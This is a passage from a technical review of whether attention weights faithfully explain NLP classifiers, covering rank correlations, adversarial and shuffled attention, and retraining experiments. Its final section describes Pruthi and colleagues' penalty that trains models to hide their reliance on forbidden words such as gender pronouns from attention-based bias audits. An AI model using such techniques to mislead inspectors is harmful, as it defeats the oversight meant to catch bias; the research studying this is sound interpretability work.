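Agreement between some pairs of methods fell almost to zero. On sentences from film reviews, the τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the recurrent model and 0.05 for DistilBERT. For Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, it fell from 0.81 to 0.04.

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. If established methods disagree with each other on a transformer, disagreement with them alone does not show that attention is wrong. They also argued that heatmaps that look alike can have uncorrelated rankings. In one example, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", but the mean τ was 0.01. Finally, there may be no single correct ranking. If two words together create a contradiction between sentences,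 it is hard to say which is more important.

The objection is strong for transformers and for pairs of texts, but weaker for recurrent models classifying film reviews, the case that started the dispute. There, the five methods agreed with one another, with τ between 0.44 and 0.87, even excluding comparisons between each SHAP method and the method it is based on. Attention's correlations with the same methods were between 0.11 and 0.25. LIME uses no gradients, yet it agreed with the gradient-based methods much better than attention did. Irrelevant words and the lack of a unique ranking should have affected all these comparisons, so they can't explain why attention agreed less. The objection therefore doesn't overturn Jain and Wallace's finding about recurrent classifiers of reviews, but the same test can't settle the question for transformers.

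Attention is sometimes among the methods that agree most. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared explanation methods for text summarisation and found that, on one dataset, attention and DeepLIFT had the highest rank correlation of any pair, 0.64.

### Words that count against the prediction

None of these rank correlations tested whether attention shows if a word supported the prediction or opposed it. Jain and Wallace, for example, used the size of the gradient and the size of the change in output, so a word that strongly opposed the prediction counted as important. But a reader may well take a dark word on a heatmap as evidence for the prediction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified the review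 as negative, but attention gave positive weights to both phrases.

They remove the feature with the largest score and check the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the score is positive and the confidence rises, the explanation has the direction of the feature's effect wrong, which they call a faithfulness violation. The table shows how often violations occurred, averaged over three ways of removing a feature.

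| Explanation | Non-transformer models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

The transformers in this experiment answered questions about images, so the results may not hold for models that process only text. The attention weights were barely better than random scores, and so were the two methods that use gradients without attention. Multiplying each weight by its gradient worked better than using either alone.

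The missing sign explains only part of the violations in Liu and colleagues' results, although they consider it the main cause. On restaurant reviews, attention alone had a violation rate of 31%. Adding only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 16%, adding only its size reduced it to 15%, and adding both reduced it to 2%. Size alone also did slightly better than sign alone on image questions, and much better on news topics, with a rate of 7% against 18%. Size doesn't indicate direction, so part of the problem is that the feature with the largest attention weight is often not the one with the largest effect.

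A high weight on "good service" may be correct if the heatmap is meant only to show that the phrase influenced the output. The heatmap becomes misleading when someone presents the highlighted words as the model's reasons for a negative verdict.

### Tests on generative language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradients on seven open language models, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than today's leading systems. Instead of correlating one method with another, they compared each method with chance. For every text they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and changed the rest. They then calculated how much of the prediction remained:

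retention = (s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

Here, s is the model's score for its original answer, given the kept tokens, an empty text or the full text. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%.

In their illustration, attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The score for "positive" is 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty text and 0.72 for the two highlighted words alone. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the full text's 0.28 gain over the empty text, a retention of 0.79. If this is higher than the retention of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

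The comparison with chance corrects for the common error of reading too much into a large drop, since removing most of a text usually damages a prediction whichever tokens remain. Redundant evidence also counts less against an explanation in this test than in Serrano and Smith's. If a review contains two decisive words, removing one may not change the prediction, but keeping either one may be enough to preserve it.

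Basu and Chakraborty tested each method on 28 combinations of model and dataset, using four English datasets. When they deleted the other tokens, attention had a higher win rate than the gradient in 25 of the 28. Attention's win rate ranged from 44.0% for GPT-2 to 94.9% for Qwen, both on full film reviews. Four of attention's results were below 50%, but these were close to chance, between 44.0% and 49.4%. The gradient had 14 results below 50%, the lowest being 29.5%. In several short reviews, the gradient for one Llama model ranked "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous".

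This undermines the use of plain gradients as a standard for judging attention in such models. Where the gradient picks out "a", attention weights that agreed with it would be worse explanations. It also weakens Bastings and Filippova's advice to prefer saliency methods, at least for simple gradients. Basu and Chakraborty did not run Integrated Gradients on the larger models because of its memory requirements. The results were different for BERT, an older transformer that classifies text without generating it. On film reviews, gradients were significantly better than chance in 57.4% of cases and attention in 33.2%. On the other four BERT datasets, neither method had a significant result in any case.

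The attention scores in these experiments are averages over all layers and heads, so the win rates apply only to that average. The heatmap of any particular head could do better or worse.

The results also depend heavily on what happens to the tokens outside the top 20%. Basu and Chakraborty tried both deleting them and replacing them with tokens from other texts, which keeps the input the same length. For one Llama model on sentence pairs, the win rate of attention fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. For the same model on full film reviews, it rose from 71.3% to 91.8%, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. For Qwen on sentence pairs, the two methods gave 77.3% and 77.5%. In five of the 28 combinations, the choice of method determined whether attention passed the 55% win rate that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence.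 The gap was larger in a smaller trial with GPT-2, where attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and about 13% when mask or padding tokens replaced the removed words.

Replacing tokens is not clearly better than deleting them, because the new tokens may add evidence of their own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from both methods and treating the gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. The wording of the prompt also adds uncertainty. Across five prompts for the same sentiment task, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%.

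One of the datasets includes the words people highlighted as reasons for the correct answer. For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty measured the overlap between these highlights and the top 20% of tokens, then compared it with the win rate, text by text. The correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04 for both attention and gradients. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.14, but not a strong one. Neely and colleagues had suggested having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the use at hand. On these texts, such a check would have helped little in finding the heatmaps that were faithful to the model.

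## Replacing the attention weights of a trained model

The comparisons so far changed the model's own weights only by removing some of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter use the term exclusivity for the requirement that very different weights lead to a different prediction. Testing this requires giving the model weights that it did not compute. Jain and Wallace did this in two ways. In both, they ran the trained encoder on a text, kept the hidden states and the output layer fixed, and changed only the weights used to average those states.

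### Shuffling the weights

For each test text, they randomly reassigned the learned weights among the tokens, recomputed the average and the output, and measured the TVD from the original output. They repeated this 100 times and compared the median TVD with the largest learned weight in the text, because readers are most likely to take a heatmap as an explanation when one word is very dark. In many texts the output hardly changed, although moving the weight away from that word should change it a lot if the word were responsible for the prediction.

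One example is a film review whose writer considers leaving the theatre and calls the film a waste of time. The attention heatmap highlights "waste", and the model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the attention weights changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006.

When the probability is this close to zero, it can barely change even if the raw score θ · c changes a lot. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 takes an increase of 0.70 in the raw score, while an increase of 0.04 produces the same TVD for a review at 0.50. No decrease in the raw score could lower a probability of 0.01 by more than 0.01. The small median therefore shows that the model stayed confident, but the weighted average may still have changed.

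The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a hospital record carried the diabetes code, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens, absent from records without the code, identify these records almost with certainty, so the predicted probability drops when those tokens lose their weight.

### Searching for the most different weights

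In the second test, an optimiser searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the learned ones while the output stays almost the same. Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights p and q by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / m_t) + ½ Σ_t q_t ln(q_t / m_t), with m_t = (p_t + q_t) / 2

It is 0 for identical weights and ln 2, about 0.69, when no token has weight in both sets. For each text, the optimiser looked for k substitutes α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ for the learned weights α̂:

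maximise f = Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k−1)) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

The first sum rewards distance from the learned weights, and the second rewards distance between the substitutes. The limit ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes to many possible answers can add up to a large TVD. In practice Jain and Wallace turned the limit into a penalty and maximised

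f − (λ/k) Σ_i max(0, TVD(ŷ(α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(α̂)) − ε), with λ = 500

Their paper has a plus sign before the penalty, but maximising requires subtracting it. For each text, they recorded the largest JSD among the substitutes that stayed within ε.

For many texts this JSD was close to the maximum of 0.69. When the model had learned a large weight for one token, very different substitute weights were only slightly harder to find. In the film review, the optimiser moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, and that the adversarial weights may explain it equally plausibly. Diabetes was again the exception, with a low JSD for positive records and a high one for negative records.

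Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that inserted weights are not the model's own applies here, since nobody has shown that any setting of the scoring function's parameters would put the weight on "was". They also object that the adversarial weights are optimised separately for each text. The weight can fall on "was" in one review and on an unrelated word in the next, whereas a real model has to use the same scoring function for all its inputs.

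These objections refute the claim that the substitute weights explain the model's prediction equally well, because the model did not use those weights and perhaps could not have produced them. They do not affect the narrower finding that the output layer would have given the same answer if it had received the average computed with the substitute weights. To test the broader claim, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce different attention weights.

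### Why such weights exist

Let the contribution of a token be θ · h_t, the raw score that the model would give if this token had all the weight. Suppose that a text has three tokens with contributions 3, 1 and −1. Then three quite different sets of weights lead to the same raw score:

| Weights | Raw score |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.8 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 1.2 + 0.6 − 0 = 1.8 |
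| (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 2.1 + 0 − 0.3 = 1.8 |

A text with T tokens has T attention weights, and requiring them to sum to one removes one degree of freedom. A linear output layer followed by a softmax produces K class probabilities that depend only on the K − 1 differences between the raw scores, so keeping the probabilities fixed removes K − 1 more. This leaves T − K free dimensions, or more if some of these conditions are redundant. For 179 tokens and two classes, the result is the 177 mentioned earlier. Because the attention softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, the learned weights can always move at least a little in every free direction. The count depends only on how many vectors the model averages, so it also applies to the neighbours of a node in a graph.

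Even when a text has many free dimensions, its weights may not be able to move far. Suppose that one token contributes 3 and all the others contribute −1. A raw score of 1.4 then requires a weight of exactly 0.6 on the first token, however long the text is. Only the remaining 0.4 can move, so the JSD cannot exceed 0.28. Positive diabetes records are probably similar. Records in that dataset average 1,858 tokens and so have far more free dimensions than film reviews, yet the optimiser could not find very different weights for the positive ones.

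The geometry also explains why adversarial heatmaps look extreme. JSD is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the set of permitted weights, and with two classes each corner puts nonzero weight on at most two tokens. In the three-token example, the corners are (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3). If the model had learned (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the first corner would be the best adversary, with a JSD of 0.13. Wiegreffe and Pinter show a film review in which Jain and Wallace's procedure put all the weight on one arbitrary word. That is possible only if the word's hidden state is enough to produce the prediction by itself. Such a result is another sign that evidence is copied across hidden states, which is different from finding that the learned weights had no effect.

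Outputs can also stay stable because the hidden states are very alike. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity as conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text. Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. For ordinary recurrent encoders it was between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. When the states lie in a narrow cone, every weighted average of them lies in the same cone, so shuffling the weights may not change the output much.

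Mohankumar and colleagues then trained encoders with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Across their datasets, shuffling the weights changed the outputs of these models much more than those of the ordinary ones. Conicity is an imperfect measure of the problem, though. Adding one long vector to every hidden state would raise it without affecting the difference between any two weighted averages, since the weights sum to one. What limits the effect of new weights is the spread of the contributions:

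|θ · c′ − θ · c| ≤ (largest contribution − smallest contribution) × ½ Σ_t |α′_t − α_t|

where α′ and c′ are the new weights and the new average.

The dimension count also works without the output layer. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (Joshi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for one attention step in a language model. If the value vectors have length d and the text has more than d + 1 tokens, some different sets of weights produce exactly the same weighted average, so swapping one of these sets for another changes nothing later in the network. With value vectors of length 64, as in the original transformer, this happens once the text has at least 66 tokens.

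Joshi and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B attend to only the highest-scoring 2% of tokens at each step while generating text. Its results on retrieval, mathematics and programming tasks stayed within two points of those with full attention, so the exact sizes of the many small weights matter little for these tasks. The experiment provides no evidence that the largest weights are interchangeable, because it kept them.

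Naim and Asher respond to the dimension count with efficient attention, a projection that removes every free direction from the weights but keeps their sum and the output. The output therefore determines the projected weights. All three sets of weights in the table above have the same projection, (0.533, 0.333, 0.133).

They also offer a proof that the projected weights are never negative, but the proof fails. With the same three contributions, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become (0.818, 0.333, −0.152). The projection also discards the model's original weights, which is a more serious problem for explanation. For a classifier with one raw score, each projected weight is a linear function of the token's contribution (in the table, 0.233 plus a tenth of the contribution). Anyone who knows the contributions and the final score can therefore calculate the projected weights without knowing the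 original ones.

### Models that do without learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned whether Jain and Wallace's tasks suited the test. They retrained the same classifier with attention fixed to equal weights on all hidden states. The table compares the two versions by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds.

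| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

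Using uniform weights lowered scores on the two news datasets by almost nothing, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later experiments, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They argued that when uniform weights do just as well on a task, finding substitute weights that leave the output unchanged is not evidence against attention. They kept SST as a borderline case, though its score fell by practically the same amount as that of 20 Newsgroups. Jain and Wallace had reported a score of 0.81 for the same SST model, so the scores from two training runs of the same design differed by more than the scores with learned and uniform weights did.

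The argument explains why the test is unfair to attention, but it doesn't support using a heatmap to explain a news classifier. It also concerns a different model from the one that Jain and Wallace tested. A classifier trained with uniform attention weights can adapt its hidden states to them, so its success shows that the task doesn't require learned attention, not that a model trained with attention ignores its attention weights.

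In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained some models with uniform weights from the start, and inserted uniform or shuffled weights into others only after training. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for additive attention on recurrent encoders. For translation, it gives the changes in BLEU points, which measure overlap with reference translations.

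| Task | Score with learned weights | Trained with uniform weights | Uniform weights inserted | Shuffled weights inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
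| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On IMDB and Yelp, the trained models relied on their learned attention weights more than the tasks required. Most of their predictions were still correct after these weights were shuffled. In a sample of film reviews with shuffled weights, annotators found the three most heavily weighted words irrelevant in 88% of cases, yet the model classified 84% of the reviews correctly.

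The losses on the other tasks were far larger, and Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning when there are two texts but acts only as a gate when there is one. A gate is a component that multiplies a signal by a number to control how much of it passes through. Their proof relies on the similarity between the two formulas, and it does not show that a gate cannot explain anything. For example, a gate that lets the word "waste" through and holds back the rest of a review also affects the verdict.

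The design of the two-text models explains much of the contrast. As Vashishth and colleagues describe them, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first text, and the second text affects only the weights. With uniform weights, the second sentence therefore can't affect the SNLI model's answer, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give. Attention is necessary in these models, but it remains open whether the word with the largest weight decided the answer.

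### Variation between random seeds

Jain and Wallace did not measure how much attention weights differ between normally trained models. Wiegreffe and Pinter did so by training the main classifier with eight more random seeds, which set the initial parameter values, and computing the JSD between each model's weights and the original's for each text. They plotted the JSD against the largest weight, as Jain and Wallace had done for the adversaries.

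On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar across seeds, so the adversarial weights there are unusual. But on negative diabetes records, ordinary retraining already produced widely different weights, so an adversary with a high JSD is less impressive.

Each heatmap describes a separate model with its own hidden states, so differences between seeds do not show that any of the heatmaps is unfaithful. The differences do undermine a common use of heatmaps in medicine and elsewhere, which is to learn about the records. If a new seed moves the highlights to other words while the predictions stay good, the highlights reveal little about which words distinguish patients without diabetes. Stable weights do not prove importance either. On SST, the weights were similar across seeds even though uniform weights worked almost as well.

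### Whether the weights played a part

The adversarial search shows that different weights can produce the same output. It can't show that the weights have no effect on the output, because it keeps only changes that leave the output unchanged. For example, with contributions 3, 1 and −1, replacing the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with (0.4, 0.6, 0) has no effect, but replacing them with (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) lowers the raw score from 1.8 to 0.2 and the probability from 0.86 to 0.55.

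In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) reject causal explanations from attention on other grounds, but they reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. They argue that if unexpected weights lead to the same prediction, the weights may show another causal route from the input to the output. Finding this route doesn't refute the first one, and the route isn't false just because it is counterintuitive.

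In one of Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, one sentence says that John travelled to the garden, another says that Sandra did, and the question is where Sandra is. Replacing the learned weights, which favour "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, with adversarial weights that favour "garden" in the sentence about John changes the output by only 0.003. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) uses this example to illustrate the case against attention as explanation, since John's location is irrelevant to the question. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the result unsurprising because both positions hold the right kind of word.

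Yet the difference between the two heatmaps matters to a developer. A model that took its answer from John's sentence would be right by luck and would fail as soon as John went somewhere else. The developer could not detect this from the answer "garden" but might detect it from the weights, if the recurrent network has not already mixed the two sentences.

Shuffling is better evidence than the adversarial search of how much the weights mattered, because nobody selected the shuffles for their effect. The model never trained with shuffled weights, but that mainly casts doubt on large changes in the output. If the weights matter, unfamiliar ones should disturb the output, so their unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for an output that barely changes. When the prediction for a film review stays about the same under most of 100 shuffles, it did not depend much on which hidden state had the largest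 weight, and a heatmap that presents one dark word as the reason for the verdict exaggerates the importance of that word's weight.

For a positive diabetes record, the same test supports using the heatmap as an explanation. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter responded to such differences by warning against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and advising researchers to test attention separately for each task.

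## Training a model to attend elsewhere

Jain and Wallace's optimiser looked for substitute attention weights one text at a time, so no model had produced the weights it found. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second classifier to copy the predictions of an ordinary one while computing very different attention weights. The second classifier has to do this for every text in the dataset with a single set of parameters.

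### One adversary for a whole dataset

For each text, the adversary a minimises its distance from the base model b in predictions, minus a reward for its distance in attention:

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

KL(α_a ‖ α_b) = Σ_t α_a,t ln(α_a,t / α_b,t)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has no fixed upper limit. For a given text, it is largest when the adversary puts all its weight on the token to which the base model gave the least. In "what a waste", that token is "a", with a base weight of 0.090, so the largest possible divergence is ln(1/0.090) = 2.41. The number λ sets how much the divergence counts relative to a change in the predicted probability. At λ = 0.0008, a divergence of 2.41 would offset a change of about 0.002 in that probability.

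For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with 10 to 16 values of λ. The table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose attention weights had an average JSD of more than 0.4 from the base model's. The λ = 0 column is for a model trained only to imitate the base model's predictions.

| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, adversary | TVD at λ = 0 | TVD, adversary | JSD, adversary |
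|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.514 |

Even a model trained only to imitate the base model does not match it exactly, and making the attention different added only 0.003 to 0.009 to the average TVD. Wiegreffe and Pinter chose these models by their test scores, which inflates the F1 values a little, but neighbouring values of λ gave similar results.

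They then plotted TVD against JSD as λ increased. A concave curve, which rises early, would mean that even a modest change in attention substantially changes the predictions, and would support attention as explanation. A convex curve, which stays low until near the end, would mean that the weights are easy to manipulate. Most of the curves were convex. On IMDb, the adversary reached a JSD of 0.615 with a TVD of 0.022 and an F1 of 0.905. At a JSD of 0.691, close to the maximum, F1 was still 0.888. The weights were hardest to manipulate on positive diabetes records, whose curve was nearly concave. Over all diabetes records, F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646, below the 0.706 of the classifier with uniform weights.

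Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the convex curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they also pointed out that Jain and Wallace's results, which came from searching text by text, lay well below the curves and so greatly exaggerated how easy it is.

SST was unusual in that the adversary could change the attention weights greatly with little effect on the predictions. The TVD was 0.032 for the pure imitator and only 0.039 at a JSD of 0.624. Uniform weights changed the predictions even less than the adversary did for the same distance in attention. Training was also erratic, and raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514. Yet ordinary retraining with new random seeds had produced very similar weights on SST, so weights can be stable across runs and still change easily when training is designed to change them.

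Researchers have since interpreted the experiment in opposite ways. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, summarise it as showing that attention cannot change significantly without affecting performance. The IMDb results contradict that summary. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk in 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe said that a slow rise in the curve is evidence against attention as a faithful explanation and a fast rise is evidence for it. They added that even a fast rise can be interpreted as evidence against it, because the differences in prediction are small throughout and the variation between random seeds is high.

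### A simple network guided by borrowed weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones. They built a simple network with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, which processes each word separately. They fixed the network's attention weights in advance for each text, in both training and testing. The table shows the F1 scores for four sources of weights, with the adversary trained at λ = 0.001.

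| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

With the ordinary classifier's attention weights, the simple network scored within 0.022 F1 of that classifier on every dataset. On both sets of film reviews, it scored lower with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones. Its F1 on SST with the adversary's weights was 0.592, below the 0.67 that a model would score by calling every sentence positive.

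Anaemia is the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive records and the few telltale words in them, which are hard for an adversary to replace. As a result, the adversary's weights stayed closer to the originals, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere. The explanation depends entirely on this small difference. They had trained an anaemia adversary with a JSD of 0.666, but did not report how well its weights guided the simple network.

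The diagnostic shows that the learned weights identify words that are useful for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe this as "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". The test cannot show that the weights are a faithful explanation, because a faithful explanation describes what a particular model did and so has to depend on that model. The recurrent classifier might give "waste" a high weight but base its prediction on something else, and the simple network would still benefit from that weight.

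Borrowed weights may also reveal the recurrent classifier's prediction, because it computes them after processing the whole text. Suppose it put most of its weight on a full stop in every positive review and on a comma in every negative one. The simple network could then classify the reviews by punctuation alone, and the weights would score very well on the test. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the heatmaps look sensible, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation, but a high score can't rule it out.

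A low score is just as ambiguous. The adversary may put its weight on "was" because its recurrent network has encoded its prediction in the hidden state at that position. The weight would then describe the adversary correctly, but it would not help the simple network, whose only input at that position is the word "was".

### Moving the evidence between hidden states

Two later studies suggest that this is roughly what adversaries do. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with the same loss on a recurrent classifier and a small two-layer, single-head transformer. In one version they reused the parameters of the trained base model and optimised for different attention. In the other they trained a whole new model. Both versions produced attention weights far from the originals, with a JSD of 0.57 to 0.67, but their accuracy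 differed.

| Encoder and dataset | Base model | Adversary with base parameters | Adversary trained anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent, 20 Newsgroups | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Meister and colleagues infer that the new models redistribute information among the hidden states, so that it is available wherever attention is placed. Even before retraining, the recurrent model classified 76% of IMDb reviews correctly with almost no overlap between the new weights and the old. Guessing would give 50%, so the hidden states that had received little attention already held much of the evidence.

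Wen and colleagues trained the same kind of adversary on seven classification datasets and checked whether its heaviest weights still fell on the hidden states that reveal most about the output. They mostly did, and the rank correlation fell by at most 0.09 on any dataset. Together with the failed diagnostic, this suggests that the adversary's weights remain a fair guide to its own hidden states but a bad guide to the words at those positions. Heatmaps are therefore misleading when they print a hidden state's weight on top of a word.

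The method did not produce different weights for question answering or for pairs of sentences. This fits the finding of Vashishth and colleagues that models need attention when a task involves two texts. However, the failure is weak evidence that no adversarial model exists, and in translation, another training method did move attention away from its usual place.

### A penalty on forbidden words

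That method comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. De-Arteaga and colleagues had inspected the attention on words such as "she" to check occupation classifiers for gender bias. Pruthi and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer with something to hide could pass such an inspection. They drew up a list of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

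R = −λ ln(1 − A), where A is the total attention weight on forbidden words

A is called the attention mass. With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.6 when A is 0.99, 0.69 when A is 0.5, and 0.01 when A is 0.01. The penalty does not require the model to imitate another model, and it does not constrain how attention is distributed among the permitted words.

They designed or chose four classification tasks so that the forbidden words would be needed for full accuracy:

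- **Occupation:** the model decides whether a short biography describes a surgeon or another physician. The forbidden words indicate gender. Removing nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians made gender more predictive.
- **Gender:** the labels of Wikipedia biographies depend only on their pronouns, which are forbidden.
- **Sentiment:** each film review from SST comes with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review is forbidden.
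- **Admission:** the model predicts from a reference letter whether a university accepted the student. The student's percentile and rank are forbidden.

The table compares models trained without the forbidden words, with them, and with them under the penalty at λ = 1. For BERT, which has twelve heads per layer, the table reports the attention mass of the head that attends most to forbidden words, since an auditor might inspect the heads one by one.

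| Model and task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary mass | Penalised accuracy | Penalised mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | < 0.01% |
| Recurrent, gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | < 0.000001% |
| Recurrent, sentiment | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 61.0% | 0.07% |
| Recurrent, admission | 74.7% | 77.5% | 4.9% | 74.2% | < 0.01% |
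| BERT, occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | < 0.001% |
| BERT, gender | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | < 0.0001% |
| BERT, sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.2% | < 0.001% |
| BERT, admission | 68.2% | 74.7% | 28.9% | 75.9% | < 0.01% |

The gender task gives the clearest evidence that a model can use words its heatmap shows it barely attending to. A recurrent model is right 63.3% of the time when the pronouns are removed from its input, so one that is always right must be using them, even if its heatmap shows little attention on them. The recurrent model for sentiment lost much of its accuracy, and Pruthi and colleagues treat that task as the only outlier. But the recurrent model for admission also fell to about the level it reaches without the forbidden words, so it may have stopped using them, in which case its heatmap would be accurate.

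They also tried tasks in which the model produces a sequence. When the model reverses a list of random tokens, for example, each output depends on one particular input, and the penalty applied to attention on that input. That input's share of the attention dropped from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy fell from 100% to 99.8%. Models without attention reached 84.1%. In English-to-German translation, attention was harder to shift without hurting performance. Reducing the attention on the matching words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered the BLEU score by 0.7 points, and reducing it to 1.1% lowered the score by 3.8. The resulting BLEU score of 20.6 was still higher than with uniform weights (18.5) or no attention (14.9).

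### How the forbidden words reach the output

In a recurrent model, a pronoun can affect the output through its neighbours' hidden states. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on all pronouns to exactly zero in the trained gender model. The model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly.

A model that applies attention directly to word vectors has no such route, and the same intervention reduced its accuracy to about 50%. It compensated with longer vectors. Each word adds its weight times its vector to the average, so a small weight on a long vector can have the same effect as a large weight on a short one. In the gender task, the attention mass on pronouns fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, which vectors about 124 times as long would fully offset. The pronoun vectors grew considerably during training, but this was not necessary in the recurrent model.

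The workaround also varied with the random seed. Some of the sequence models attended one or two positions away from the correct token, and others put all their attention on the first hidden state.

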